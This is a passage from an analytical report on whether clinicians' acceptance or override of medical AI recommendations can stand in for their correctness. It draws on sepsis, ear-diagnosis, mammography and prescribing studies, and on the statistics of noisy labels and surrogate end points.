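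Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four patients from historical records. All four patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the clinicians decided on intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They treated the first patient without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations from an existing model, first as text alone and then with one of two explanatory charts. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

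From the transcripts they identified four patterns of behaviour:

- **Ignore** (seven clinicians): the advice never influenced a decision, though it sometimes raised or lowered the clinician's confidence.
- **Negotiate** (twelve): the clinician took some parts of the advice and rejected, changed or postponed others.
- **Consider** (three): the clinician either followed the advice completely or set it aside, usually following it when unsure.
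- **Rely**, also called trust (two): the clinician accepted at least part of the advice every time.

Negotiation is hard to record as a yes or no. One clinician agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if they didn't work. A log would record this as a rejection if it closed after one hour, but might record it as an acceptance if it closed after three. Others accepted the treatment but not the dose. In the more recent *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians also often chose individual suggestions from an AI's advice. One accepted appropriate tests but rejected a thyroid drug that the AI had recommended before the diagnosis was confirmed.

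Counting matching decisions also overstates the influence of advice. With the AI, clinicians chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time, or in roughly 30 of 72 decisions, but they would have matched it 33% of the time without the AI. The researchers coded only 12 of the 72 decisions as the clinician fully changing course to follow the AI. If a log records acceptance whenever the final order matches the advice, most of those acceptances may be coincidence.

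The explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident, but didn't noticeably change how often they followed it. The average may hide opposite effects. One clinician moved from vasopressors to fluids after a chart showed that few colleagues would have restarted the drug. Another rejected a recommendation because a chart attributed it to a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure, and the clinician couldn't see why that would favour fluids. This override was a response to the rationale, but if the log had linked it to a low explanation score, it would have looked like evidence that low-scoring explanations accompany wrong recommendations.

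None of this shows which decisions were right. Sivaraman and colleagues chose sepsis partly because the best treatment for an individual patient is largely unknowable. They measured agreement with the model, the treating clinician and most of the senior physicians in the study, but did not treat any of these as the correct answer.

### Five reasons for an override

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose sorting overrides by cause before learning from them. They work at Altitude, a company that developed the ideas while running a clinical AI system for chronic disease, and the paper is a framework without validation results. They describe validation as "underway". Their taxonomy has five types:

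| Type | Why the clinician overrides | Does it bear on correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something the system doesn't, such as that the patient isn't taking a prescribed drug | Yes: the advice may fit the record but not the patient |
| Judgment | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | Yes, if the clinician is right |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | No |
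| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence, such as a required specialist sign-off | Not by itself, though the rule may exist for a clinical reason |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | No |

The examples and causes come from Singh and colleagues; the last column applies them to correctness. Singh and colleagues use the types for a slightly different purpose, to decide which part of the system to update. They would use judgment overrides to change how the system ranks treatments, context overrides to improve its picture of the patient, and capability overrides to identify clinicians who need support. They would discard workflow overrides.

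None of the taxonomy's five types fits the clinician who rejected sepsis advice because of its chart. The nearest is judgment, but that clinician may not have objected to the treatment itself. A developer setting a threshold on explanation scores would need a sixth type for objections to the rationale.

Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so software would have to infer the type from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's earlier overrides, other clinicians' responses to the same recommendation and any stated reason. Cho and colleagues' results suggest that stated reasons can mislead, and other clinicians' responses can too. If most skilled clinicians accept a recommendation that a less experienced one rejects, the software will tend to attribute the rejection to a lack of capability, even if the less experienced clinician has noticed a real problem.

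### Weighting responses by capability

Singh and colleagues illustrate the danger of capability overrides with the example of a 67-year-old patient who has heart failure. The system correctly recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. Clinician A, an experienced internist, checks the patient's blood results and accepts. Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it, and refers the patient to a cardiologist. Clinician C, who accepts 95% of recommendations, accepts this one without evaluating it. The log records two acceptances and an override, but only A's response is evidence of whether the recommendation was right.

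Now suppose that 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation for B's reason. The acceptance rate is 30%, and a system that learned from it would stop recommending a drug that helps. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*, and their remedy is to give skilled clinicians' responses more weight. Each clinician gets a capability score κ between 0 and 1 for a particular area of medicine, and the weight is

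β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

where β₀ is a minimum weight for everyone and β₁ sets how much skill adds. The paper gives no values for either. Take β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, give the 35 less skilled clinicians the paper's illustrative capability of 0.2, and give the other 15 an invented capability of 0.9. Treating the weights as votes, which simplifies the paper's statistical model:

| Clinicians | Response | Weight each | Total weight |
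|---|---|---|---|
| 35 less skilled | Override | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 10.5 |
| 15 skilled | Accept | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 15.0 |

The weighted acceptance rate is 15.0 / 25.5, or 59%, so the drug is still recommended. But if β₀ were 2, the weights would be 2.2 and 2.9 and the rate would be only 36%. Weighting preserves the recommendation only if the developer sets a large enough gap between the weights for skilled and less skilled clinicians, and the developer can't tell from the responses alone how large that gap should be.

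Capability is also difficult to measure. The system would first estimate it from credentials, experience and specialty. Later it would rate clinicians as more capable the better its current ranking of treatments predicted their responses. This is circular, because the system learned the ranking from clinicians it had already rated as capable. If the ranking mostly favours the system's recommendations, Clinician C, who accepts nearly all of them, is highly predictable and may receive a high capability score. Singh and colleagues say that the system could detect such a clinician only after enough patient outcomes had accumulated.

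### When skilled clinicians share a bias

Singh and colleagues raise the most serious objection to their own weighting. Skilled clinicians may share a mistaken habit from their training or workplace, and giving them more weight would amplify it.

In the example of 50 clinicians, suppose instead that the recommendation is wrong for these patients, that the 15 skilled clinicians accept it out of habit, and that the other 35 override it for good reason. The log is identical to the one in the table above, so we cannot tell the two situations apart from the responses. The weighted acceptance rate is still 59%, but now the weighting has turned a correct majority into a minority.

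Another of the paper's illustrations has the same problem. In it, experienced internists override the drug recommendation 15% of the time and early-career nurse practitioners override it 80% of the time. Singh and colleagues take the 15% to mean that the recommendation is right in about 85% of cases. That follows only if experienced internists accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. Giving their responses more weight still assumes that agreement measures correctness, but for a smaller group of clinicians.

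The kidney alerts suggest that clinicians may share habits. Reviewers judged 32.9% of physicians' overrides appropriate, compared with 22.1% of nurse practitioners', so even among physicians about two-thirds of overrides were inappropriate. A system that relied only on physicians' responses would have learned to discount many valid alerts. In the sepsis study, eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the usual guideline of giving fluids before vasopressors, and five, mostly the more experienced, judged it by their own practice. Sivaraman and colleagues point to some evidence that earlier vasopressors could help. They couldn't tell whether the AI was right, but a strong shared preference among clinicians would have counted against it either way.

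Singh and colleagues would guard against shared bias by comparing the system's preferences with guidelines, other sites and, above all, patient outcomes. They would test the trained system on cases with known outcomes and reject it if the treatments it preferred were associated with worse ones. This test requires outcomes that are eventually observed, such as a hospital admission within 90 days, and they acknowledge that records often miss slow decline or care received elsewhere. It also requires a way to separate the effect of the decision from how ill the patient already was. A patient referred to a cardiologist may end up in hospital because the drug was started late, or because the case was already severe, as the clinician had recognised.

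Some of this may be feasible for heart failure managed over years. But when no later event confirms a diagnosis, a developer has no outcomes with which to correct the capability weights, and would need independent judgements of at least some cases to find out whether the most trusted clinicians were right.

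## When agreement and correctness move together

Suppose a hospital obtained independent judgements of 1,000 recommendations and compared them with its log. In this invented example, clinicians accepted 850 recommendations, of which 68 were wrong, and overrode 150, of which 60 were wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 782 | 68 | 850 |
| Overridden | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| All | 872 | 128 | 1,000 |

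Clinicians accepted 85% of the recommendations, and 87.2% of all the recommendations were correct. The two figures are close only because the 90 correct recommendations clinicians rejected nearly cancel out the 68 wrong ones they accepted.

### From correctness to agreement

These clinicians accept correct recommendations at a rate of a1 = 782/872 = 0.897 and incorrect ones at a rate of a0 = 68/128 = 0.531. Since a1 is higher than a0, they can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones to some extent, but they still accept more than half of the incorrect ones.

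Let p(s) be the probability that a recommendation with explanation score s is right, and m(s) the share of such recommendations that clinicians accept. Clinicians accept some right recommendations and some wrong ones, so

m(s) = a1(s) × p(s) + a0(s) × [1 − p(s)] = a0(s) + [a1(s) − a0(s)] × p(s)

For the table as a whole, this gives 0.531 + 0.366 × 0.872 = 0.850.

Now assume that a1 and a0 are the same at every score. Agreement then rises in a straight line with accuracy, from 53.1% if every recommendation is wrong to 89.7% if every one is right. Applying these two rates to the four score bands from the first section gives:

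| Score S | Share correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 95% | 87.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85% | 84.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% | 78.7% |
| below 0.4 | 50% | 71.4% |

Agreement puts the bands in the right order, but it compresses a 45-point range of accuracy into 16.5 points. Small differences in agreement therefore stand for large differences in accuracy. Solving the equation for p shows how large:

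p = (m − a0) / (a1 − a0)

Agreement of 85% means accuracy of 87.2%, as in the table. If agreement in another score band is 80%, accuracy there is (0.80 − 0.531) / 0.366, or about 73.5%. A five-point drop in agreement corresponds to a drop of nearly 14 points in accuracy.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same equation applies when a language model grades other models' answers. The paper takes the solution for p from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to correct estimates of how common a disease is for errors in the test. Lee and colleagues point out that raw approval overstates low accuracy and understates high accuracy. The crossover is at an accuracy of a0 / (a0 + 1 − a1), which is 75% for a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. For the clinicians in the running table it is 83.7%,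 so 85% agreement slightly understates accuracy and 80% agreement overstates it.

The clinic wants at most 10% of the recommendations it shows to be wrong. At 90% accuracy, these clinicians would accept 86.0% of recommendations and override 14.0%. If a developer substituted overrides for errors and required an override rate of at most 10%, no threshold would meet the target. The clinicians reject 10.3% of correct recommendations, so even a system that made no errors would exceed that limit, and the gate would withhold every recommendation.

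### What can tilt the agreement curve

If a1 and a0 change with the score, agreement can rise for reasons other than correctness. The slope of the agreement curve separates those reasons. Writing a prime for the rate of change as s increases,

m′ = (a1 − a0) × p′ + p × a1′ + (1 − p) × a0′

The term (a1 − a0) × p′ reflects the change in accuracy, which is the part developers want. It is only a fraction of the true change because clinicians discriminate imperfectly. With the rates in the running table, a five-point rise in accuracy adds only 1.8 points to agreement. If a1 equalled a0, as it would for a clinician who accepts 95% of everything without looking, a change in accuracy would not affect agreement.

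The term p × a1′ reflects the change in clinicians' willingness to accept correct recommendations. Most recommendations in the running table are correct, so this change gets most of the weight. A two-point rise in a1 adds 1.7 points to agreement, nearly as much as the five-point rise in accuracy does. This may be good for patients, because clinicians reject fewer correct recommendations, but it doesn't mean that higher-scoring recommendations are more accurate.

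The term (1 − p) × a0′ reflects the change in clinicians' willingness to accept errors. It has little weight when errors are rare, so it is hard to notice. If a0 rose by 10 points in the running table, clinicians would accept about 13 more wrong ones per thousand recommendations, and agreement would rise by 1.3 points. A 3.5-point improvement in accuracy would raise logged agreement by the same amount.

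Rearranging the equation gives the condition for directional validity:

p′ = [m′ − p × a1′ − (1 − p) × a0′] / (a1 − a0)

As long as a1 is greater than a0, a rise in agreement that exceeds the contributions from changes in a1 and a0 implies a rise in correctness. If those contributions are zero or negative, any rise in agreement is enough. The log supplies m′ but none of the other quantities.

We can expect a1 and a0 to vary for at least two reasons. First, an explanation may persuade clinicians. In the false-reliance study described earlier, physicians resisted far less of the wrong advice when it came with a citation. Second, the cases may differ. A rationale tends to be clearer when the patient has a textbook presentation, and clinicians may also find it easier to recognise good advice and catch bad advice about such a patient. That would raise a1 and lower a0 as the score increases, even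 if clinicians never saw the explanation. Hiding the explanation therefore removes one source of variation but doesn't guarantee constant rates.

The requirement that a1 exceed a0 can also fail. Clinicians who share a mistaken habit may reject correct advice that contradicts it and accept wrong advice that repeats it. When this happens, a1 is below a0, and higher agreement means lower accuracy even if both rates are constant.

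### A reversal

The next example compares two score bands with 1,000 recommendations each. Recommendations in the higher band are less accurate but have more convincing explanations.

| | Lower score band | Higher score band |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, p | 80% | 70% |
| Acceptance when right, a1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Acceptance when wrong, a0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 720 of 800 | 679 of 700 |
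| Wrong recommendations accepted | 80 of 200 | 240 of 300 |
| Agreement | 80.0% | 91.9% |

Accuracy falls by 10 points, but agreement rises by almost 12. The slope equation accounts for the whole rise in agreement if each term uses the average of the two bands. Lower accuracy reduces agreement by 3.35 points, greater acceptance of right recommendations adds 5.25 points, and greater acceptance of wrong ones adds 10.

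A developer with only the log would see 200 overrides in the lower band and 81 in the higher one, and might set the threshold so that clinicians saw only the higher band. Clinicians would then accept 240 wrong recommendations per 1,000 shown, instead of 80.

Clinicians in both bands accept right recommendations more often than wrong ones. Showing that clinicians have some ability to judge the advice is therefore not enough, because they also need to apply it about equally well at every score.

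A developer who applied the lower band's rates to the higher band would get an accuracy of (0.919 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 104%. That is impossible, so the developer would know that the rates had changed. But a smaller shift would produce a believable number, and the developer would have no warning.

Reversals of this kind also occur in real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models judge answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with an answer key. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but its approval rate was 12.7 points lower with one judge and 11.5 points lower with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

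The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5. With one judge, the gap between a1 and a0 was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. With the other, it was 0.18 and 0.53. Correcting the approval rates with a single set of error rates for both models made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33.0 and 21.8 points. Fiedler compared two models rather than two score bands, and the raters were software rather than clinicians, but the equation is the same, and the problem requires only a difference in how well raters judge the two groups.

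### What happens to ranking measures

Developers often use the AUC (called AUROC in the previous section) to summarise how well a score separates correct recommendations from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random correct recommendation scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A developer who doesn't know which recommendations were correct can compute only the AUC against agreement, which compares accepted recommendations with overridden ones.

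Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove how the two are related:

AUC against agreement = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β) / 2

Here, α is the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong (68/850 = 0.08 in the running table), and β is the share of overridden recommendations that are right (90/150 = 0.60). A score with a true AUC of 0.80 would have an AUC against agreement of 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.34 = 0.596.

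The result is easier to follow by picking one accepted and one overridden recommendation at random:

- In 36.8% of pairs (0.92 × 0.40), the accepted one is right and the overridden one is wrong. The score ranks the accepted one higher 80% of the time.
- In 4.8% of pairs (0.08 × 0.60), it is the other way round, and the score ranks the accepted one higher only 20% of the time.
- In the remaining 58.4%, both are right or both are wrong, so the score does no better than a coin toss.

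The weighted average is 0.596. More than half of the comparisons are between recommendations that don't differ in correctness, and these pull the average towards 0.5.

The formula assumes that, given whether a recommendation is right, its score carries no further information about whether the clinician will accept it. In other words, a1 and a0 are constant across scores. The formula also requires α + β < 1, which is equivalent to a1 > a0.

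If the assumption holds, a developer who compares two scores against agreement will, given enough data, pick the one that better predicts correctness. But the absolute AUCs are misleading. In the running table, even a score that perfectly separated right from wrong would reach only 0.66 against agreement, so a developer who saw 0.60 might discard a good score. Measuring against agreement also shrinks the differences between scores, so true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 become 0.596 and 0.580. By the usual approximation, an AUC near 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.024 in a log with 850 acceptances and 150 overrides, so chance could easily hide the difference.

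Menon and colleagues prove a similar result for one way of choosing a threshold. The *balanced error* is the average of the share of wrong recommendations that the gate shows and the share of correct ones that it withholds. The threshold that minimises the balanced error against agreement also minimises it against correctness. In the table of four score bands, both calculations give 0.6. But they also show that this is essentially the only error measure whose best threshold can be found without knowing either the noise rates or the overall accuracy. A clinic with a different target, such as having no more than 10% of the shown recommendations be wrong, can't find its threshold from the log alone.

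A weaker assumption also preserves the ranking. According to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in clinical machine learning, the noise may vary from case to case, provided that a case with a higher probability of the true label always has a higher probability of the recorded one. The best possible score for predicting the recorded label is then also the best for predicting the true one. For a gate, a1 and a0 could then change with the score as long as agreement still rose whenever correctness did. This condition is almost the definition of directional validity, so a developer would need evidence about correctness to know whether it held.

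The two bands in the reversal violate even this weaker assumption. A developer who used the band as the score would get a true AUC of 0.43, worse than chance. But the AUC against agreement would be 0.62, slightly higher than the 0.60 for the good score in the running table.

### The surrogate paradox

This problem also arises in clinical trials. When measuring survival would take years, a trial may instead measure a surrogate end point that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or a laboratory value. In a well-known failure, physicians prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death, but follow-up showed that the drugs increased mortality.

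Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, used the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can occur even when a surrogate meets the formal criteria proposed until then. Knowing whether a treatment raises or lowers the surrogate, and whether raising the surrogate improves or worsens the outcome, is therefore not enough to predict whether the treatment improves or worsens the outcome.

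The reversal above has the same structure, with a higher explanation score as the treatment, agreement as the surrogate and correctness as the outcome. Clinicians agree more often with recommendations that have higher scores. In both bands, the recommendations they accept are correct more often than those they override, yet recommendations with higher scores are correct less often than those with lower scores.

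In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave conditions under which the paradox cannot occur. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as three questions to ask about a surrogate, and each has a counterpart for explanation scores.

A treatment might harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Similarly, whatever raises the explanation score may also be associated with more errors. This can happen, as in the faithfulness test by Bolla and colleagues, where wrong answers scored higher than right ones.

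Agreement, the surrogate, is associated with correctness, the outcome, largely because of confounding, meaning that both depend on a third factor. Here that factor is the patient's condition, which the clinician has examined. A recommendation is already right or wrong when the clinician responds, so accepting it can't make it right. A better-written explanation can change the clinician's response without changing anything about the patient.

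A persuasive explanation may raise agreement, the surrogate for correctness, mostly among clinicians who lack the expertise to judge the advice. The extra acceptances would then come from the people whose acceptance is least informative about whether the advice is correct, while clinicians who can judge it would respond as before.

A researcher who can answer "probably not" to all three questions can have more confidence in the surrogate. Agreement fails this test, at least on confounding. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so agreement may still move in the same direction as correctness. A developer needs some other reason to think so, such as evidence that a1 and a0 are stable.

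A more formal version appears in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), which draws on a 2024 proof by Parast and colleagues. Applied to a gate, it has three requirements:

| Requirement | In the reversal |
|---|---|
| Accepted recommendations are right more often than overridden ones | Met: 90% against 40% in the lower band, 74% against 26% in the higher |
| Clinicians accept at least as many recommendations at higher scores | Met: 92% against 80% |
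| Among recommendations with the same response, those with higher scores are right at least as often | Not met: accuracy falls from 90% to 74% among accepted recommendations and from 40% to 26% among overridden ones |

Accuracy can't fall as the explanation-quality score rises if clinicians accept more recommendations, accepted recommendations are more accurate than overridden ones, and neither group becomes less accurate. Under these conditions, a higher score moves recommendations from the less accurate group to the more accurate one. Logged agreement is enough to confirm the first condition but not the other two, which depend on whether the recommendations were correct.

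Some statisticians instead ask how likely the paradox is. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, start from a completed study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, then allow the relationship between them to differ by a controlled amount in a new study that measures only the surrogate. They then estimate the range of effects the treatment may have on the unmeasured outcome. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, extend the approach to several completed studies and estimate the probability of the paradox in the new one.

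A developer can do a rough version of this by hand. Suppose agreement is 80% in one score band and 85% in the next, and the running table's rates apply to the lower band. If those rates stay constant, accuracy rises from 73.5% to 87.2%. If a1 doesn't change, an increase in a0 from 0.53 to 0.72, or 19 points, would cancel that gain. With any larger increase, accuracy would be lower in the band with more agreement. In the false-reliance study, adding a citation reduced physicians' resistance to wrong advice by 57 points. Two neighbouring score bands will usually differ less than answers with and without a citation, but the comparison suggests that a five-point rise in agreement is a small margin for inferring higher accuracy.

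### Testing the direction with ear diagnoses

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that report both how clinicians responded to AI advice and whether the advice was right. Three otology professors and ten residents classified 100 endoscopic images of the ear as chronic otitis media (a perforated eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later they classified the same images again, this time after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The study counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the label on which two experienced otologists had independently agreed. By that standard, the AI was right on 95 of the 100 images.

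In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's. Yi and colleagues counted the AI's diagnosis as accepted if the clinician's second diagnosis matched it, which happened 395 times (79.2%). The accepted diagnosis was right in 379 of those cases (95.9%). Clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in the other 104 cases, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of them (31.7%).

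The AI was right in at most the remaining 71 of the 104 rejected cases. The number may be lower because, with three possible diagnoses, the clinician and the AI can both be wrong. The AI's overall accuracy sets a minimum. It was wrong on five images, each seen by 13 clinicians, for a total of 65 wrong suggestions. Clinicians accepted 16 of these after initially disagreeing, so at most 49 were among the rejections. The AI was therefore right in at least 55 rejected cases. Yi and colleagues also report how many diagnoses changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and those counts narrow the range to between 64 and 69 cases, or 62% to 66% of rejections.

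So clinicians did agree with the AI more often when it was right. Its diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they switched to it and in less than 70% of those where they didn't. Among the initial disagreements, a1 was about 0.85 and a0 about 0.30, a wider gap than in the running table.

The overrides were still a poor record of the AI's errors. Of the 104 diagnoses that clinicians rejected, only 35 to 40 were wrong. A developer who treated each override as an error would estimate the AI's accuracy in these disagreements at 79%, but it was about 89%.

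The picture also changes with experience. The same reasoning gives a range for each group:

| Readers | AI's diagnosis accepted after initial disagreement | AI right when accepted | AI right when rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 otology professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 48 of 50 | 13 to 15 of 26 |
| 5 senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 152 of 157 | 10 to 16 of 30 |
| 5 junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 179 of 188 | 32 to 40 of 48 |

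The AI was right in at least two-thirds of the cases where a junior resident rejected its diagnosis, but in little more than half of those where a professor did. Agreement doesn't reliably rank the groups either. Senior residents accepted more of the AI's diagnoses than junior residents did, although the AI was probably right slightly more often in the juniors' disagreements (89% to 93%) than in the seniors' (87% to 90%). If a hospital's junior staff saw more of the recommendations in one score band, agreement in that band could change for this reason alone.

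These rates are less certain than the number of readings suggests. The estimate of a0 comes from 13 people's reactions to five images on which the AI was wrong. The clinicians also always read the images first without the AI and then with it, so some changes may reflect learning or ordinary inconsistency. In 33 readings, a clinician who had initially agreed with the AI's correct diagnosis switched to a wrong one, and the AI can hardly have caused that. Some of the apparent acceptances and rejections are presumably accidental too.

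The standard of correctness is also a problem. The researchers dropped every image on which the two otologists disagreed, which removed many of the cases where judging AI advice is hardest. The AI was also trained on labels from the same two otologists. If they shared a mistaken habit, the AI could have learned it, and the researchers would then have scored the mistake as correct and a clinician who rejected it as wrong.

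Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of standard can matter. They had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on a public repository's labels. Judged by those labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing the labels and found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. Whether the students appeared to rely too much on the AI depended on how the researchers counted the ambiguous images. The panel isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since its members often disagreed about the exact grade (kappa 0.18). But a1 and a0 can change depending on who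 decides what counts as right.

Yi and colleagues showed the clinicians only the AI's diagnosis, without a confidence score, a heatmap or any other explanation. Their results support using agreement as a rough guide to correctness when clinicians judge a diagnosis alone. The results can't show whether a1 and a0 would stay the same if each diagnosis came with a rationale and some rationales were more persuasive than others.

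## How the explanation changes the clinician's agreement

A system that scores explanations usually also shows them to clinicians. If convincing explanations raise a1 or a0, part of any rise in agreement comes from the explanation text rather than from accuracy (see the slope equation in the previous section).

### Why clinicians accept advice they would not have given

Automation bias doesn't depend on an explanation. A clinician who expects the software to be right checks less and accepts more of its recommendations, so a1 and a0 both rise. Usually a0 has more room to rise, because clinicians already accept most correct recommendations. People also defer to an algorithm more often when its output is hard to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

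Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

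The gap overstates the harm, because correct suggestions presumably made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to an AI rather than how they use a real product.

Even a clinician who thinks the case through can anchor on the AI's answer, starting from it and not moving far enough away. Suppose an AI suggests 20 units of insulin, and a clinician who would have chosen 12 settles on 17. If the log counts any dose within 20% of the suggestion as agreement, anchoring has turned an override into an acceptance. This happens whether 20 units was right or wrong, so anchoring also raises both a1 and a0.

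A list of possible diagnoses can have a similar effect. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021), when the AI's list contained the right diagnosis, physicians who saw the list were correct in 84.1% of cases, compared with 72.7% for physicians who did not see it. When the list did not contain the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it were correct in 30.7% of cases, compared with 38.6% for those who did not. Both differences are in the direction expected from anchoring, but neither was statistically significant. Accuracy over all cases was similar, at 57.4% with the list and 56.3% without it.

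Persuasion works through the content and style of the rationale. It raises a1 if the rationale gives a doubtful clinician good reasons to accept correct advice. If rationales for wrong advice contain visible mistakes, they help clinicians reject the advice and a0 falls, as developers hope. If they read as well as rationales for correct advice, a0 rises too. Many researchers suspect that fluent language models raise a0 in this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

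Confirmation occurs when the clinician and the model share a mistaken belief, such as a habit of prescribing antibiotics for viral sore throats. As the previous section explained, a shared habit raises a0 and can push a1 below it. A rationale can strengthen the effect by supplying fresh arguments for the habit. (Shared mistakes also produce correlated errors, which cause trouble for the statistical models discussed later.)

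Persuasion by the rationale, automation bias, anchoring and shared beliefs can each lead a clinician to agree, and the log entry is the same in every case. Hiding the rationale removes persuasion but not the other three.

### An experiment with 257 medical students

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. The participants were 257 students in their clinical years at a medical school in Wuhan. Each answered 15 prescribing questions, for 3,855 decisions in total. The questions came from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical training and licensing, and each had five options and one right answer. The advice came from GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the bank correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help.

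The study had a two-by-two design. Half the students saw the AI's reasoning and half did not. Within each half, some saw a single recommendation and others the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Each student divided 100 percentage points among the five options before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Payment depended on accuracy under a rule that rewards honest probabilities. "Accuracy" here means the probability a student gave the right option after seeing the advice.

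| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

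(The published differences come from unrounded figures.) Since the AI was right on 73% of questions, the net effect was a gain of 3.3 points. The lower rows show that explanations had large effects when the student and the AI disagreed about the right answer, moving students towards the AI whether it was right or wrong. When both were wrong, explanations made little difference because students already gave the right answer almost no probability.

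Khanna and colleagues also measured *belief revision*, the distance between a student's first and second sets of probabilities, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It ranges from 0 for no change to about 1.41 for a complete switch from one option to another. Explanations increased belief revision by 0.030 when the advice was right (from 0.473 to 0.503) and by 0.084 when the advice was wrong (from 0.677 to 0.761). The researchers conclude that explanations impair students' ability to tell good advice from bad.

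Even without an explanation, students revised more in response to wrong advice, probably because right advice more often repeated what they already thought. Explanations for wrong advice therefore had more room to increase agreement. But the reason hardly matters to a developer who uses agreement as a proxy, because the log shows more agreement either way.

We can estimate the size of the distortion from another of their measures, the change in the probability that students placed on the AI's recommended option. Explanations increased this shift by 2.3 points when the recommendation was right, by 7.7 points when it was wrong, and by 3.8 points overall. GPT-4o was right equally often in both groups, but a developer who saw agreement rise by 3.8 points and assumed the constant acceptance rates of the running table would infer that accuracy had risen by 3.8 / 0.366, or about 10 points.

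The 2.3-point figure is also well below the 6.3-point gain in final accuracy when the advice was correct. The students who saw explanations may have started with slightly better answers, or those who did not may have moved away from correct recommendations more often. The benefit of explanations in this experiment could be somewhat smaller than 6.3 points.

### A model of persuasion

Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a modified form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a student gives drug B a probability of 30% and the AI, which is right 73% of the time, recommends it. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four options, each gets 27% / 4 = 6.75%. The student should then believe in B with probability

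(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) = 82%

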